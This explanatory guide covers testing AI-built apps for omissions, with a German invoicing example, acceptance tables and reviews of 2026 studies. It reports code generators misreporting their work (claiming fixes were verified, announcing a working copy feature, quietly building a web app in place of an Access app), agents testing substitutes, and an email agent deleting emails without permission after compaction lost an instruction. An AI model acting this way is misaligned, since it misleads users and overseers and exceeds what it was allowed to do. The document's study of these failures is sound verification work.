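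The owner of the invoicing app can ask a code generator for a similar list of how the app handles dates, tax and numbers, but still has to test the app, because a chatbot's summary of its own code may not match what the code does. The researchers' lists had to match their apps because they built each app from its list by fixed rules.

### Finding out what should be there

Users of the what-if apps had no test oracle (an independent source for the correct result), because they were using the apps to answer questions they couldn't answer themselves. Omissions are also hard to see on a screen, which shows only what the program contains. An invoice that is missing its second VAT line looks complete.

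The invoicing owner is in a better position, because they can get the right result from an old invoice, a calculator or a tax adviser. It is best to write down the expected results before opening the app, because a plausible number on the screen is easy to accept. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, people who had tested their own programs without a written specification still overestimated how correct the programs were.

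An owner who does not know the exact answer may still know how two answers should relate. If one book carries 1,40 € of VAT, ten copies should carry 14,00 €.

Small businesses already check other kinds of AI output against outside sources. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 firms in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023, mostly about AI-written text but also about images and voices. A partner at a Kenyan law firm called AI answers to legal questions "really Americanised" and told staff to go back to the original laws and government reports. The firm's librarian checks legislation against the official gazette. The head of a Kenyan outdoor company paid for a voice tool for a month, then dropped it because it mispronounced local names and training it would have taken too long.

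These workers could read or hear what didn't fit, because the AI's output was what their customers would get. A similar fault in an app may appear only when someone enters a certain value or opens a certain page. The study shows that local people caught output that didn't fit their area when they had a finished result in front of them and knew what it should look like. It doesn't show how common such repairs are, because the researchers interviewed only regular users. The tools of 2023 were also much weaker than today's.

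### Following one value through the app

To get finished results to look at, the owner can follow a value from the keyboard to the printed page. An app handles the same value at several stages, often with separate pieces of code, and each can go wrong while the others work:

1. **Entry.** The app turns the characters that the user types into a number or a date.
2. **Display.** It turns the number or date back into text, perhaps separately for the invoice, the invoice list and the email to the customer.
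3. **Storage.** It saves the value so that it is still there tomorrow.
4. **Sorting.** It compares values to put them in order, and may compare them as text.
5. **Export.** It writes the values to a file that another program has to understand.
6. **Print.** It fits everything onto the page that the customer receives.

The owner can follow one invoice through all six stages and check everything on it at each stage, including the date, amount, tax rate and number. This avoids making 36 separate checks for six requirements at six stages.

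It is easy to forget to check whether an app saves data, because a new entry appears on the screen either way. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a system in which owners try each version of an app against conditions they set. In one example, the owner of a to-do app asked for a list of today's tasks, with the condition that a task due today must still be on the list after the page reloads. Of the 30 people who compared apps made with this system and with a simpler one, 20 preferred the *AppLooper* version and 3 preferred the other. The study doesn't show whether such conditions help owners find more faults, because it measured preference and trust, and the system also adds several AI checkers.

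### How a correct format can hide a wrong number

Number entry needs special care, because the app can store the wrong number and then display it in correct German format. For example, the owner might type a price of 1.234,50, meaning one thousand two hundred and thirty-four euros and fifty cents. Web apps are commonly written in the programming language JavaScript, whose parseFloat function turns text into a number and reads a point as the decimal separator, as in English. O'Reilly's *parseFloat()*, a page from a reference book, explains that the function stops at the first character that is not a valid part of the number and returns what it has read so far.

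The app reads 1.234 and stops at the comma, so it stores a price of one euro and 23.4 cents, about a thousandth of the real one. It then displays the price as 1,23 €, with a decimal comma and the euro sign after the amount, as the owner asked.

The function gives no warning. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, it returns a special "not a number" value when it can't convert the first character, as with "abcdefgh". Because 1.234,50 begins like an ordinary number, the function returns an ordinary number.

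How wrong the invoice is depends on what the owner types:

| The owner types | parseFloat returns | The invoice shows |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 250,00 € |
| 89,90 | 89 | 89,00 € |
| 1234,50 | 1234 | 1.234,00 € |
| 1.234,50 | 1.234 | 1,23 € |

Testing the software with a round price such as 250 won't reveal the error. With a price of 89,90, the software drops only the cents, which a busy owner may overlook.

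The generator may also fix only part of the fault, by replacing the comma with a point before calling the function. The price of 89,90 is then correct, but 1.234,50 becomes 1.234.50, the function stops at the second point, and the invoice shows 1,23 € again. A good test price therefore contains both a thousands separator and decimals, and the owner has to compare the amount as well as its format.

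### Acceptance tests for the invoicing app

The following tests cover the six stages and a few things an invoicing app in particular has to get right. All prices are before tax.

| Stage | Input | Expected result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Type a price of 1.234,50 | 1.234,50 € | 1,23 € |
| Entry | Type a price of 89,90 | 89,90 € | 89,00 € or 8.990,00 € |
| Entry | Type the invoice date 04.03.2026 without using the calendar | Payment is due on 18.03.2026 | Payment is due on 17.04.2026 |
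| Tax | Enter a chair for 200,00 € at 19% and books for 1.000,00 € at 7% | Two VAT lines and a total of 1.308,00 € | One VAT line and a total of 1.428,00 € |
| Numbering | Start an invoice, cancel it, then create two more | Consecutive numbers without repeats | A gap, or two invoices with the same number |
| Display | Find the date on the invoice, in the invoice list and in the email | 04.03.2026 each time | 03/04/2026 or 2026-03-04 in one place |
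| Storage | Close the browser and open the invoice on another device | The same customer, amount and date | No invoice, or the date 03.03.2026 |
| Sorting | Sort invoices for 89,90 €, 900,00 € and 1.234,50 € by amount | This order or its exact reverse | 1.234,50 €, 89,90 €, 900,00 € |
| Sorting | Sort invoices of 15.12.2025, 20.01.2026 and 04.03.2026 by date | This order or its exact reverse | 04.03.2026, 15.12.2025, 20.01.2026 |
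| Export | Export the amounts 89,90, 900,00 and 1.234,50 and add them up in a spreadsheet | 2.224,40 | 0, or some other total |
| Print | Print an invoice | An A4 page with every column and the firm's tax number | A cut-off column or no tax number |
| Backup | Save a backup and restore it in an empty copy of the app | Every invoice is back | An error message, or missing invoices |

Some of these failures have causes that are easy to miss. Some programs store a date as a moment in London time, so a date entered in Berlin can move back a day, because midnight in Berlin is still the previous evening in London. A spreadsheet total of 0 usually means the spreadsheet read the amounts as text.

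The values in the sorting tests matter too. An app that sorts amounts as text compares them character by character, so it puts 1.234,50 before 89,90 because 1 comes before 8. If the test used 250,00 € instead of 900,00 €, text order would be 1.234,50 €, 250,00 €, 89,90 €. That is also the correct order from largest to smallest, so the owner would probably miss the fault.

When a test fails, the owner can send the generator the whole row, including the input, the expected result and the actual result. "I typed 1.234,50 and the invoice shows 1,23 €" gives it much more information than a complaint that prices are wrong.

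### A teacher tests a school-trip app

Two case studies from Romania show how much this kind of testing can achieve. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an app for managing school trips. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no software development experience, wrote most of the request, in Romanian. Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical points. Google AI Studio, a website that builds apps from descriptions, produced the app in about seven minutes.

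The app's Romanian was excellent, including the hints that appear over the buttons, and its sample data included real Romanian schools and towns. It also enforced most of the rules in the request. For example, it rejected a second pupil with the same name and date of birth, and offered only pupils from the right class as trip participants. This is good evidence that code generators don't always fail at local languages or ignore the rules they receive.

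The testers also found many faults. The request said that pupils must be born after 2013 and be at least six years old when they enrol. The app's calendar did not offer earlier years of birth, but users could type any date, even one in the future. The paper lists this fault, yet its conclusion credits the app with enforcing all the requested rules. A pupil's age also stayed the same when a user changed the date of birth, some table headings were one column out of line with the data, and most lists were unsorted.

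The request was for a Microsoft Access application, which would run on the teacher's own computer. The generator instead built a web app that looked like Access. Its closing message described the app as "in Microsoft Access style" and as meeting all the specified requirements, so the word "style" was the only sign of the change.

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes repeated rounds of testing and repair. The testers sent the generator a list of faults and requested changes, and its reply stated that it had implemented and verified everything, but users could still type impossible birth dates. The generator fixed the dates after a second list, but its reply also falsely stated that users could now copy selected cells from reports. After the third list, the remaining tests passed, except for one copying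 feature that the testers decided to do without. In a fourth round, they tested the whole app again and found nothing new.

After each repair, they retest every fault from the previous round, regardless of what the generator reports. They also test every feature the generator added without being asked, such as a column of ages or a new menu. Once all of this works, they go through the entire original request again.

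The testing took more than 56 hours, about 17 times as long as the 3 hours and 19 minutes the generator worked. The teacher did about 80% of it. Some of the testing time went on wishes that were not in the original request, so the figure overstates the time needed to find omissions. The evidence also comes from a single app, tested by the people who wrote about it, one of whom could read code. They call the final version free of bugs, which testing cannot establish. Still, most of the faults were visible to a careful user, and the generator removed nearly all of them once the testers described them exactly.

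### What trying the app cannot reveal

Even a patient tester can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one invoice in a hundred at random, 20 trial invoices have only an 18% chance of including one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and it takes 299 to raise that chance to 95%. Picking unusual cases on purpose is much quicker, such as 31 December, 29 February, a refund or an empty customer list. By trying unusual dates, the Romanian testers found that a class from 2025 could go on a trip in 2030 or in the year 1. But an owner working alone can't easily test what happens when two employees create an invoice at the same moment.

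Access rights are harder to check because the owner, when logged in, is supposed to see everything. A simple test is to create accounts for two customers, copy the web address of the first customer's invoice and open it while logged in as the second. If the invoice appears, the app is unsafe, but it may still be unsafe if the invoice doesn't appear, because an attacker can send requests to the server without using the app's screens.

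Ordinary software tests can miss such holes too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven AI agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, many of which involved missing security measures. The runs used collections of security tasks, so the share of silent failures may be quite different for everyday apps. Some checks don't depend on trying the app. For example, the tool *FlowCheck* (2026) analyses where an app's data can go and compares this with rules the user has set.

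Some dangerous behaviour appears only after an action that a tester has no reason to try. In the Romanian app's exported database script, Christian Mancas found an instruction to delete everything that belonged to a deleted record. Deleting one county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, possibly hundreds of records. Nobody had asked for this, and the generator's message about the script gave only the instruction's technical name, "ON DELETE CASCADE", which would mean nothing to most users. A user who can't read code could discover this behaviour by deleting a county in a spare copy of the app, but would first have to think of trying it. The owner of the invoicing app can likewise delete a customer in a spare copy and check whether that customer's old invoices disappear.

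Testers also can't notice that software breaks a rule they don't know, such as the requirement for a tax identifier on German invoices. A Nigerian trainer whom Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed warned against using AI outside one's own field because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". A tax adviser who checks the owner's list of legal requirements should therefore also see a printed invoice.

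## Asking another AI model to look for what is missing

Testing an app by hand is slow; the Romanian testers needed more than 56 hours for theirs. The owner of the invoicing app might therefore paste the code into a second chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. The chatbot can read all of the code, which the owner can't, and it answers in plain German within minutes.

A second model can, for example, find any notes about unfinished work that the generator left in the code and explain them in plain language. But most omissions probably have no such note, so the second model has to notice that something is missing.

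### Why absence is harder to judge than presence

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find wrong and missing items in answer keys, the lists of answers a grader should accept. Each key listed words with a particular meaning. The researchers either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to correct the key. Two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for every key that was already complete.

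When an AI model reviews code, it can check each line that is there, but to find a missing feature, it must first identify what should be there. For example, it can check a line that charges 19% tax on a book, but if the search box is missing, there may be no line that points to the omission.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a stronger model, an easier version of the task. They supplied a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so the model didn't have to recall anything. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it proposed additions to 54% of the keys that were already complete. After they subtracted such false alarms, its detection rate for missing words was no longer clearly above zero. That correction is harsh, because proposing any unnecessary word is easier than naming the right one. Still, an owner who asks an open question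 should expect a list of "missing" features even when the app is complete.

### AI judges and clinical notes

These reviewers had no complete key to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI judges that did have the source. Their experiments concern medical notes, not code. Some doctors use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and a second model then compares the note with the transcript.

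The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. They measured how often a judge rated the faulty note lower than the other note, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

The simplest judge answered yes or no to whether the transcript supported the note. It scored 0.875 on added or altered facts and 0.500 on omissions. The researchers then told the judge to check for completeness as well, had it answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and combined eight answers instead of using one. With all three changes, the score for omissions rose only to 0.634.

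Even that overstates how useful the judge would be, since a real note doesn't come with a complete version to compare it with. When given one note at a time, the improved judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

An explicit instruction helped more with single notes. One judge's instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, and the judge flagged 13.1% of faulty notes. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised this to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. An owner should therefore add a sentence asking the model to report omissions, although the judge still missed about three quarters of faulty notes with this instruction.

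Models evidently still have trouble finding omissions when they have the source to compare with. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models saw an original document beside an edited copy and were far worse at finding deletions than insertions. The proposed explanation is that language models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves no text to attend to. Marking each deletion with a placeholder restored much of the lost performance. Nobody can mark the gaps in an app without knowing where they are, but a written requirement may help in a similar way because it gives the model something definite to look for.

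The best results on clinical notes came from that idea. One method first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then decided separately whether each fact was in the note. On a smaller, held-out set of pairs, it scored 0.786 on omissions, compared with 0.570 for a judge that gave one overall score. That judge reached 0.634 when it was given a similar list of facts but still gave one overall score. The list therefore accounted for roughly a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

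Most omissions still went undetected. A version of this method meant to flag a note only when an important fact was missing caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long instruction telling the model to follow the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The lead author's company, Composo, uses an AI judge in its evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that such judges can be improved, but results this modest do little to promote them.

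The first method caught none of 57 cases in which the deleted fact was still stated elsewhere in the note, and the second caught 4. The same problem can occur in an app. If the invoice shows 04.03.2026 but the invoice list shows 03/04/2026, a checker that looks for German dates will find one and may report that the requirement is met.

Omissions should be easier to find in software than in clinical notes, because the owner already has a list of requirements, so no model needs to extract one from a conversation, and a checker can try out the app. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different for code.

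### Reviewing code without the request

If the owner shows the second model only the code, the model can't compare it with what the owner asked for. Suppose the owner asked for customers to have 14 days to pay, but the app gives them 30. Thirty days is a normal payment term and the code is consistent, so even a highly capable model couldn't tell that the owner had asked for something else.

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, calls such a review circular and tested it in three small experiments. In each, an AI model reviewed five short functions, five times each, without a specification. Every function had one planted bug. Zietsman also wrote automated tests based on the correct rules, and these caught every bug.

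The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them in every run. The second used rules from particular trades, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. Zietsman noticed that, in the first attempt at this second experiment, the descriptions at the top of the functions stated the correct rule. This meant Claude was comparing the code with a specification, so the test could not show what a reviewer finds without one.

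Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and ran the experiment again. Claude now found three of the bugs in all five runs, a fourth in four runs, and the fifth in none. For the three it always found, the code contained other clues, such as a suspicious fixed value of 365 days. The bug it never found involved a convention for estimating interest rates between two dates, which bond traders know but most programmers don't. In all five runs on that code, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

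The third experiment used four AI tools and five more obscure rules. All four tools found a mistake in an electricity bill every time. In 20 runs, none of them noticed that a program broke a rule about which medical code can be listed as a patient's main diagnosis. In another function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five runs, but Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule each time.

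Small clues also affected detection. One function contained a leftover line that loaded a tool for calculating with time spans. When Zietsman removed that line, Amazon Q caught the function's bug in two of five runs, down from all five.

Zietsman calls the results directional, and they are too few to give reliable rates. The bugs were wrong rules rather than missing features, and the tests had an advantage because their author knew where each bug was. No AI reviewer in the experiments had the correct rules from the start, so the results don't show how much the original request would help. They do show that a reviewer without that request can be excellent at finding common mistakes but useless at checking rules it doesn't know, and that the owner can't tell from its confidence which case applies.

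German VAT rates are widely published, so a model might well flag a missing 7% rate. It is much less likely to flag a missing payment term, because the term appears only in the owner's request.

### Giving the checker the request

A model that has the request can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected between 26% and 59% of the correct solutions, depending on the collection of tasks, and accepted between 2% and 7% of the faulty ones.

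Asking for more detail often led models to reject more correct solutions. In one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its objections and propose a fix. In about 14% of all wrong rejections, the model's main objection was that the code didn't meet a requirement that nobody had stated. These models are old and the tasks were textbook functions, so current rates may be much lower.

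If the other model raises a false alarm, the owner can check it in the app in a minute. Forwarding it unchecked to the code generator can waste more time, because the generator may change something that already worked.

AI models check software better when they can use it as well as read its code. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took 412 requirements from 67 sessions in which people had built games with AI agents. Most requirements came from complaints. For example, a complaint that the player fell through the platforms became a requirement that the player could stand on them. A model drafted the requirements and a person checked them. The tested versions of the games failed 323 of the requirements and met the other 89.

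Two AI checkers labelled each requirement on a list as working, broken or impossible to verify. One only read the game's code, while the other also played the game with a simulated mouse and keyboard. With the best of three models, the checker that only read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements, and the one that also played recognised 71.1%. They confirmed working requirements at similar rates, 91.0% and 92.1%.

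The headline accuracy figures, 77.0% and 81.6%, are unweighted averages of each checker's two rates. Most of the 412 requirements were broken, so the share each checker labelled correctly overall was lower, at about 69% and 76%.

The researchers also asked the checkers to find the broken requirements without the list. They report that this was still challenging for both checkers, including the one that could play. That fits the results on answer keys and clinical notes, where the models also did better when they had something definite to check.

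Even the version with a list may be easier than an owner's task. The requirements came mostly from faults that users had noticed, so they leave out the silent omissions that nobody complained about. The requirements in each list were also either all broken or all working, which could have helped a checker guess. Using the software doesn't always help, either. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which an agent that operated websites did worse than the best judges that didn't, because it made mistakes planning and carrying out its actions.

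Evidence from using the software also helped with repairs. An agent that played the game to check its work fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that read the code. A stronger model from the same family decided which repairs had succeeded, so these figures may be too high.

### A procedure for the owner

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step follows from the evidence above. The owner needs a checker that can operate a browser, a spare copy of the app without real customer data, and the original request.

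The owner starts a new session, preferably with a model from a different company, and pastes in the whole request. The owner leaves out the code generator's closing message, because it may claim that everything is finished. Then the owner asks about one requirement at a time, splitting any that applies in several places. For example, "German dates" becomes separate questions about the invoice, the invoice list and the email.

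Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for asking one question at a time. They had a mid-sized model pick out the words on a list that fit a rule, and scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing matching words or picking wrong ones. It scored 0.396 when it wrote out the matching words, 0.528 when it filled in a form with a box for every word, and 0.761 when it judged one word at a time. Newer models may have less need for separate questions. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, it did almost as well writing out all the matching words as judging one word at a time.

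Each question should ask for something the checker can only get from the running app:

> Requirement: each product has its own VAT rate, either 19% or 7%, and one invoice can contain both. Open the app and create an invoice with a desk for 300,00 € at 19% and books for 500,00 € at 7%. Type the prices exactly as written here. Copy every tax line and the total from the screen and attach a screenshot. Then answer "present", "absent" or "could not check". Do not suggest any changes.

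The right total is 892,00 €, and an app with a single rate of 19% would show 952,00 €. The owner doesn't tell the checker either figure, and compares both with its report. A model could calculate 892,00 € without opening the app, so the question also asks for a screenshot. The question's last sentence is there because some models rejected more correct code when asked for explanations and fixes. Reporting what is on the screen should carry less of that risk than arguing about the code, though Jin and Chen didn't test this.

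The checker must be allowed to answer "could not check", because otherwise it has to guess when it can't find the export button. The owner should then try any requirement with that answer by hand.

### Measuring how often the checker is wrong

The owner also needs to know how often this checker marks a missing requirement as present. They can find out by giving it requirements they know the app doesn't meet. This is similar to planting canary requirements, except that it tests the checker instead of the generator.

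The first version of the invoicing app works well for this because the owner knows it has American dates and only one tax rate. They can ask the checker the same questions about both it and the repaired version, without saying which is which. If the checker answers "present" for the missing tax rate in the old version, that is a miss, and if it answers "absent" for the repaired version, that is a false alarm. The owner can add further controls, such as a button for payment reminders that neither version has. Some should be partly present, like a due date that appears on the invoice but not in the email, because the judges of clinical notes missed omissions when traces of the missing content remained.

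As with canaries, a perfect score on a few controls proves little. A checker that wrongly says "present" a quarter of the time would get all ten controls right about once in 18 tries.

Published error rates cannot replace the owner's own controls. When Fox and colleagues tested their two methods on real notes from commercial products, the false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4% for one method and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the other, partly because the real notes left out more than the test notes.

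The rates for games can still illustrate what a checker's answers are worth. Suppose an app has 20 requirements, two of which are missing, and the checker performs as well as the game-playing one. If every verdict that wasn't right was the opposite one, the average result would be:

| | Checker says "absent" | Checker says "present" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 requirements that are absent | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 18 requirements that are present | 1.4 | 16.6 |

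The owner would have about three alarms to check by hand, half of them false, instead of 20 requirements. When the checker reports a requirement as "present", the chance that it is missing falls from 10% to about 3%. An average of 0.6 missing requirements per app would still go undetected, so the owner should personally test the tax calculation and anything else that would be expensive to get wrong, whatever the checker reports.

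### Whether two models share the same blind spots

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a second model may miss the same omissions as the first. If two checkers each miss 30% of omissions, together they will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still miss 30% if they always miss the same ones. In Zietsman's experiments, four tools were no better than one at detecting the broken rule about diagnoses. But Gemini caught the fuel reserves problem that the other three missed, so using a model from a different company can help.

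A check against a list depends much less on the models' own knowledge. If the owner supplies the rule, the input and the expected result, the checker only has to carry out the steps and report what happens. It could do this for the diagnosis rule even if that rule never appeared in its training data. The person who writes the list has to exercise most of the judgment.

The checking model may still share some habits with the model that wrote the code. If it chooses its own test price, it may type 1234.50, in the English format, and miss the fault that turns 1.234,50 into 1,23 €. The question therefore has to include the exact characters to type.

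A list also can't expose a requirement that isn't on it. A model has to list the requirements the owner doesn't know about, such as the tax identifier. It should write this list before it sees the app, as in the best method for clinical notes, so that the app doesn't influence what it includes. Asking again may add items, but probably won't produce a complete list. When Chen and colleagues combined ten attempts by the same model, the result still contained no more than 55% of the correct entries.

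A very long list creates the opposite problem, false alarms, because no real product contains everything a model can think of. One method that Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 facts per consultation and raised an alarm on 98.7% of the complete notes. Another method caught 24.6% of omissions and raised an alarm on 2.7% of complete notes when it responded only to important facts. When it also responded to less important ones, it caught 59.0% of omissions but raised an alarm on 35.7% of complete notes. An owner who asks a model what every German invoicing app needs should therefore keep only the items whose absence would break the law or cost money, and check those one at a time.

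## Keeping requirements in place when the software changes

Suppose the invoicing app now passes every acceptance test. A month later, the owner asks for English invoices with American dates for a few American customers, checks one and finds it correct. If the same change also put American dates back on the German invoices, the English invoice wouldn't show it, and the owner would have no reason to recheck a German invoice that was right last week.

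### Why an old requirement disappears

A code generator carries out each new request by editing the existing program, and any edit can damage code that an older requirement depends on. *FlowCheck*, a tool that compares an app's data flows with rules set by the user, began with a study of such losses. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the website Lovable each built four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each app went through four stages: a first version, an added feature, a restructuring and a change to an existing feature. All three systems received the same prompts, and the researchers checked every version by hand against expectations they had written beforehand.

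They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and from every system, and sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The screen doesn't match the data | Clicking a small picture opens a different picture |
| An earlier rule disappears | The scheduler lets a speaker occupy several slots |
| A promised function is missing | The board invites users to drop cards into an archive, but dropping one does nothing |
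| A change breaks a working feature | Cards stop showing their status after the board becomes a whiteboard |
| The app saves data incompletely | After a reload, the saved favourites are different pictures |

A new request can seem to conflict with an old rule even when both can hold at once. At first, the scheduler limited each speaker to one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers per slot. Three people can share a slot while each speaks only once, but all three systems dropped the older rule. They may have treated the new request as a replacement, although the study did not investigate the cause. A request for American dates on some invoices could go wrong in the same way.

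The model may also no longer have the older rule in its input, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent software replaces the conversation with a summary (a step called *compaction*), and the summary may leave out the rule.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that had gone through compaction. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated, and another judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints overall, or 24.5% according to a different judge. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

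The researchers' explanation is that an agent can reread what it has built in the project's files, while an instruction such as "don't touch the tax calculation" may exist only in the conversation. Compaction itself is therefore unlikely to affect a finished date format, but it can remove an instruction to leave that format alone during later changes.

Losses build up because each new summary draws on the previous one. In a separate experiment by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.9 from the tenth, although the agents had explicit instructions to keep constraints. The average loss ranged from 0.5 rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

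An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that suggested which emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13.

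Compaction can explain only some regressions, because most coding sessions are never compacted. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of the coding-agent sessions it analysed, with an average of 3.7 in those sessions. But an owner who opens a new chat for each change can have the same problem without compaction, since the new session may start with the code but none of the earlier conversation.

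### How often changes break what already worked

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses with 61 tasks based on existing software projects. A simulated user introduced requirements in two to eight stages, and automatic tests checked both new and old requirements. In 642 cases across 12 models, the researchers retested a requirement that had worked at an earlier stage. It had stopped working in 73 of them (11.4%).

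The models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of its working requirements, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. These counts include only requirements that the model had got working and that later tests covered, so they leave out two regressions that GPT-6 Astra caused.

In one task, Grok 4.6 extended a chat program called NextChat. It repaired the first stage after the user reported a fault, then introduced an error while working on the second. The error remained through the last four stages while the model added profiles, a status display and colour themes. At the end, only one of the six requirements worked. A user who looked only at each new piece of code, or read only the agent's messages, could have thought the project was progressing steadily.

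Reporting a fault often did not restore the software. The simulated user could report failures up to twice per stage. Of 733 stages that failed at first, 95 passed every test after the first report and another 18 after the second, a total of 15.4%. In 19 of the 91 cases where an agent repaired a particular requirement, another stated requirement was still failing. The Romanian testers of the school-trip app did much better with repeated, exact reports, but they had more rounds and a simpler app.

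In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent's own checks either left out a relevant test of what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, an agent might successfully test an internal function while the live program still used the old code.

One comparison supports building in steps from a fixed list of requirements, with tests between steps. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures, though the agents in the staged runs also had more sessions and used far more computing. The result doesn't count against writing a full list, because the staged user also worked from one. Before each request, that user tested which parts already worked and asked only for the rest.

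Step-by-step requests work less well when the user is vague. For *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models worked on 30 long programming tasks in conversation with four kinds of simulated user. Tests at the end of each session measured how much existing behaviour had survived and how much of the requested behaviour worked:

| Simulated user | Existing behaviour preserved | Requested behaviour working |
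|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 84.6% | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 85.8% | 30.5% |
| New developer | 88.2% | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 97.5% | 78.5% |

Averaged over the four users, the share of existing behaviour preserved ranged from 77.9% for the weakest model to 96.3% for Claude Opus 5.

Real non-coders would probably get better results than the simulated one. Deng and colleagues instructed this simulated user to start with confident but wrong ideas, change direction later and never check the result. They based the four simulated users on real coding sessions, but only 27 of those sessions came from non-coders, whose goals were unusually stable. They made the simulated non-coder change direction anyway so that it would differ more from the simulated product manager.

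Like the non-coder, the product manager never checked anything, and lost almost as much existing behaviour despite keeping the same goals throughout. Changing goals therefore probably explains little of the gap between the non-coder and the architect. The architect's systematic testing may have helped, but the architect also knew the code and gave precise requests, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

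The 11 models compared this way produced more working features when given all requirements at once than in conversation with any user except the architect. This is compatible with the results of Feng and colleagues, whose simulated user stated each requirement exactly and knew from tests what was missing.

### Stating a rule by pointing at the screen

*FlowCheck* offers another way to recheck requirements, which doesn't depend on trying the app or asking a model. The user opens the app and completes the sentence "When I take [action], these update: [component]" by clicking on buttons, fields and other parts of the screen. In a shop, the user could click the button that applies a promotional code, then the total that should change. With the code box as the source of the change, the tool records the rule in this form:

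`P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1`

Here A is the user's action, w means the program writes a new value, and r means it reads one. The rule requires that whenever someone clicks the button, the program updates the total using what is in the code box. A 1 means "always" and a 0 means "never". The tool doesn't estimate a probability, despite the notation.

The tool then translates the rule into fixed queries for CodeQL, a program that turns source code into a searchable database of the paths the code can take. For this rule, it asks three things:

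1. Does any path from the button lead to a new total?
2. Does every path from the button do so?
3. Does the new total depend on the code box?

In the researchers' example, the app fails the check because it displays "Discount applied!" but never updates the total. Checking the same code against the same rule always gives the same result, whereas a model's judgment can vary.

To test the tool, the researchers had Claude Code build four small apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app and introduced 30 faults that broke about half of the rules. *FlowCheck* found all 30, with no false alarms. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, using three prompts. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 faults when its prompt included a list of requested features and a checklist of unusual cases.

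The models mostly missed faults that affected only one path through the code or involved two separate parts of the app. For example, a booking page updated the total for up to four guests but not for more. Models sometimes found a fault but dismissed it. One classed a missing update for certain customers as harmless because the app's current settings never reached that code.

Unlike the models, *FlowCheck* had the exact rules that the faults broke, so some of its advantage may come from having those rules. When the models first wrote their own rules for the Amazon-like app, Claude found 6 of 7 faults instead of 5, DeepSeek 5 instead of 3, and Gemini 4 instead of 3. Each model also ran only once per prompt in the main comparison, so its score could easily have been a little higher or lower.

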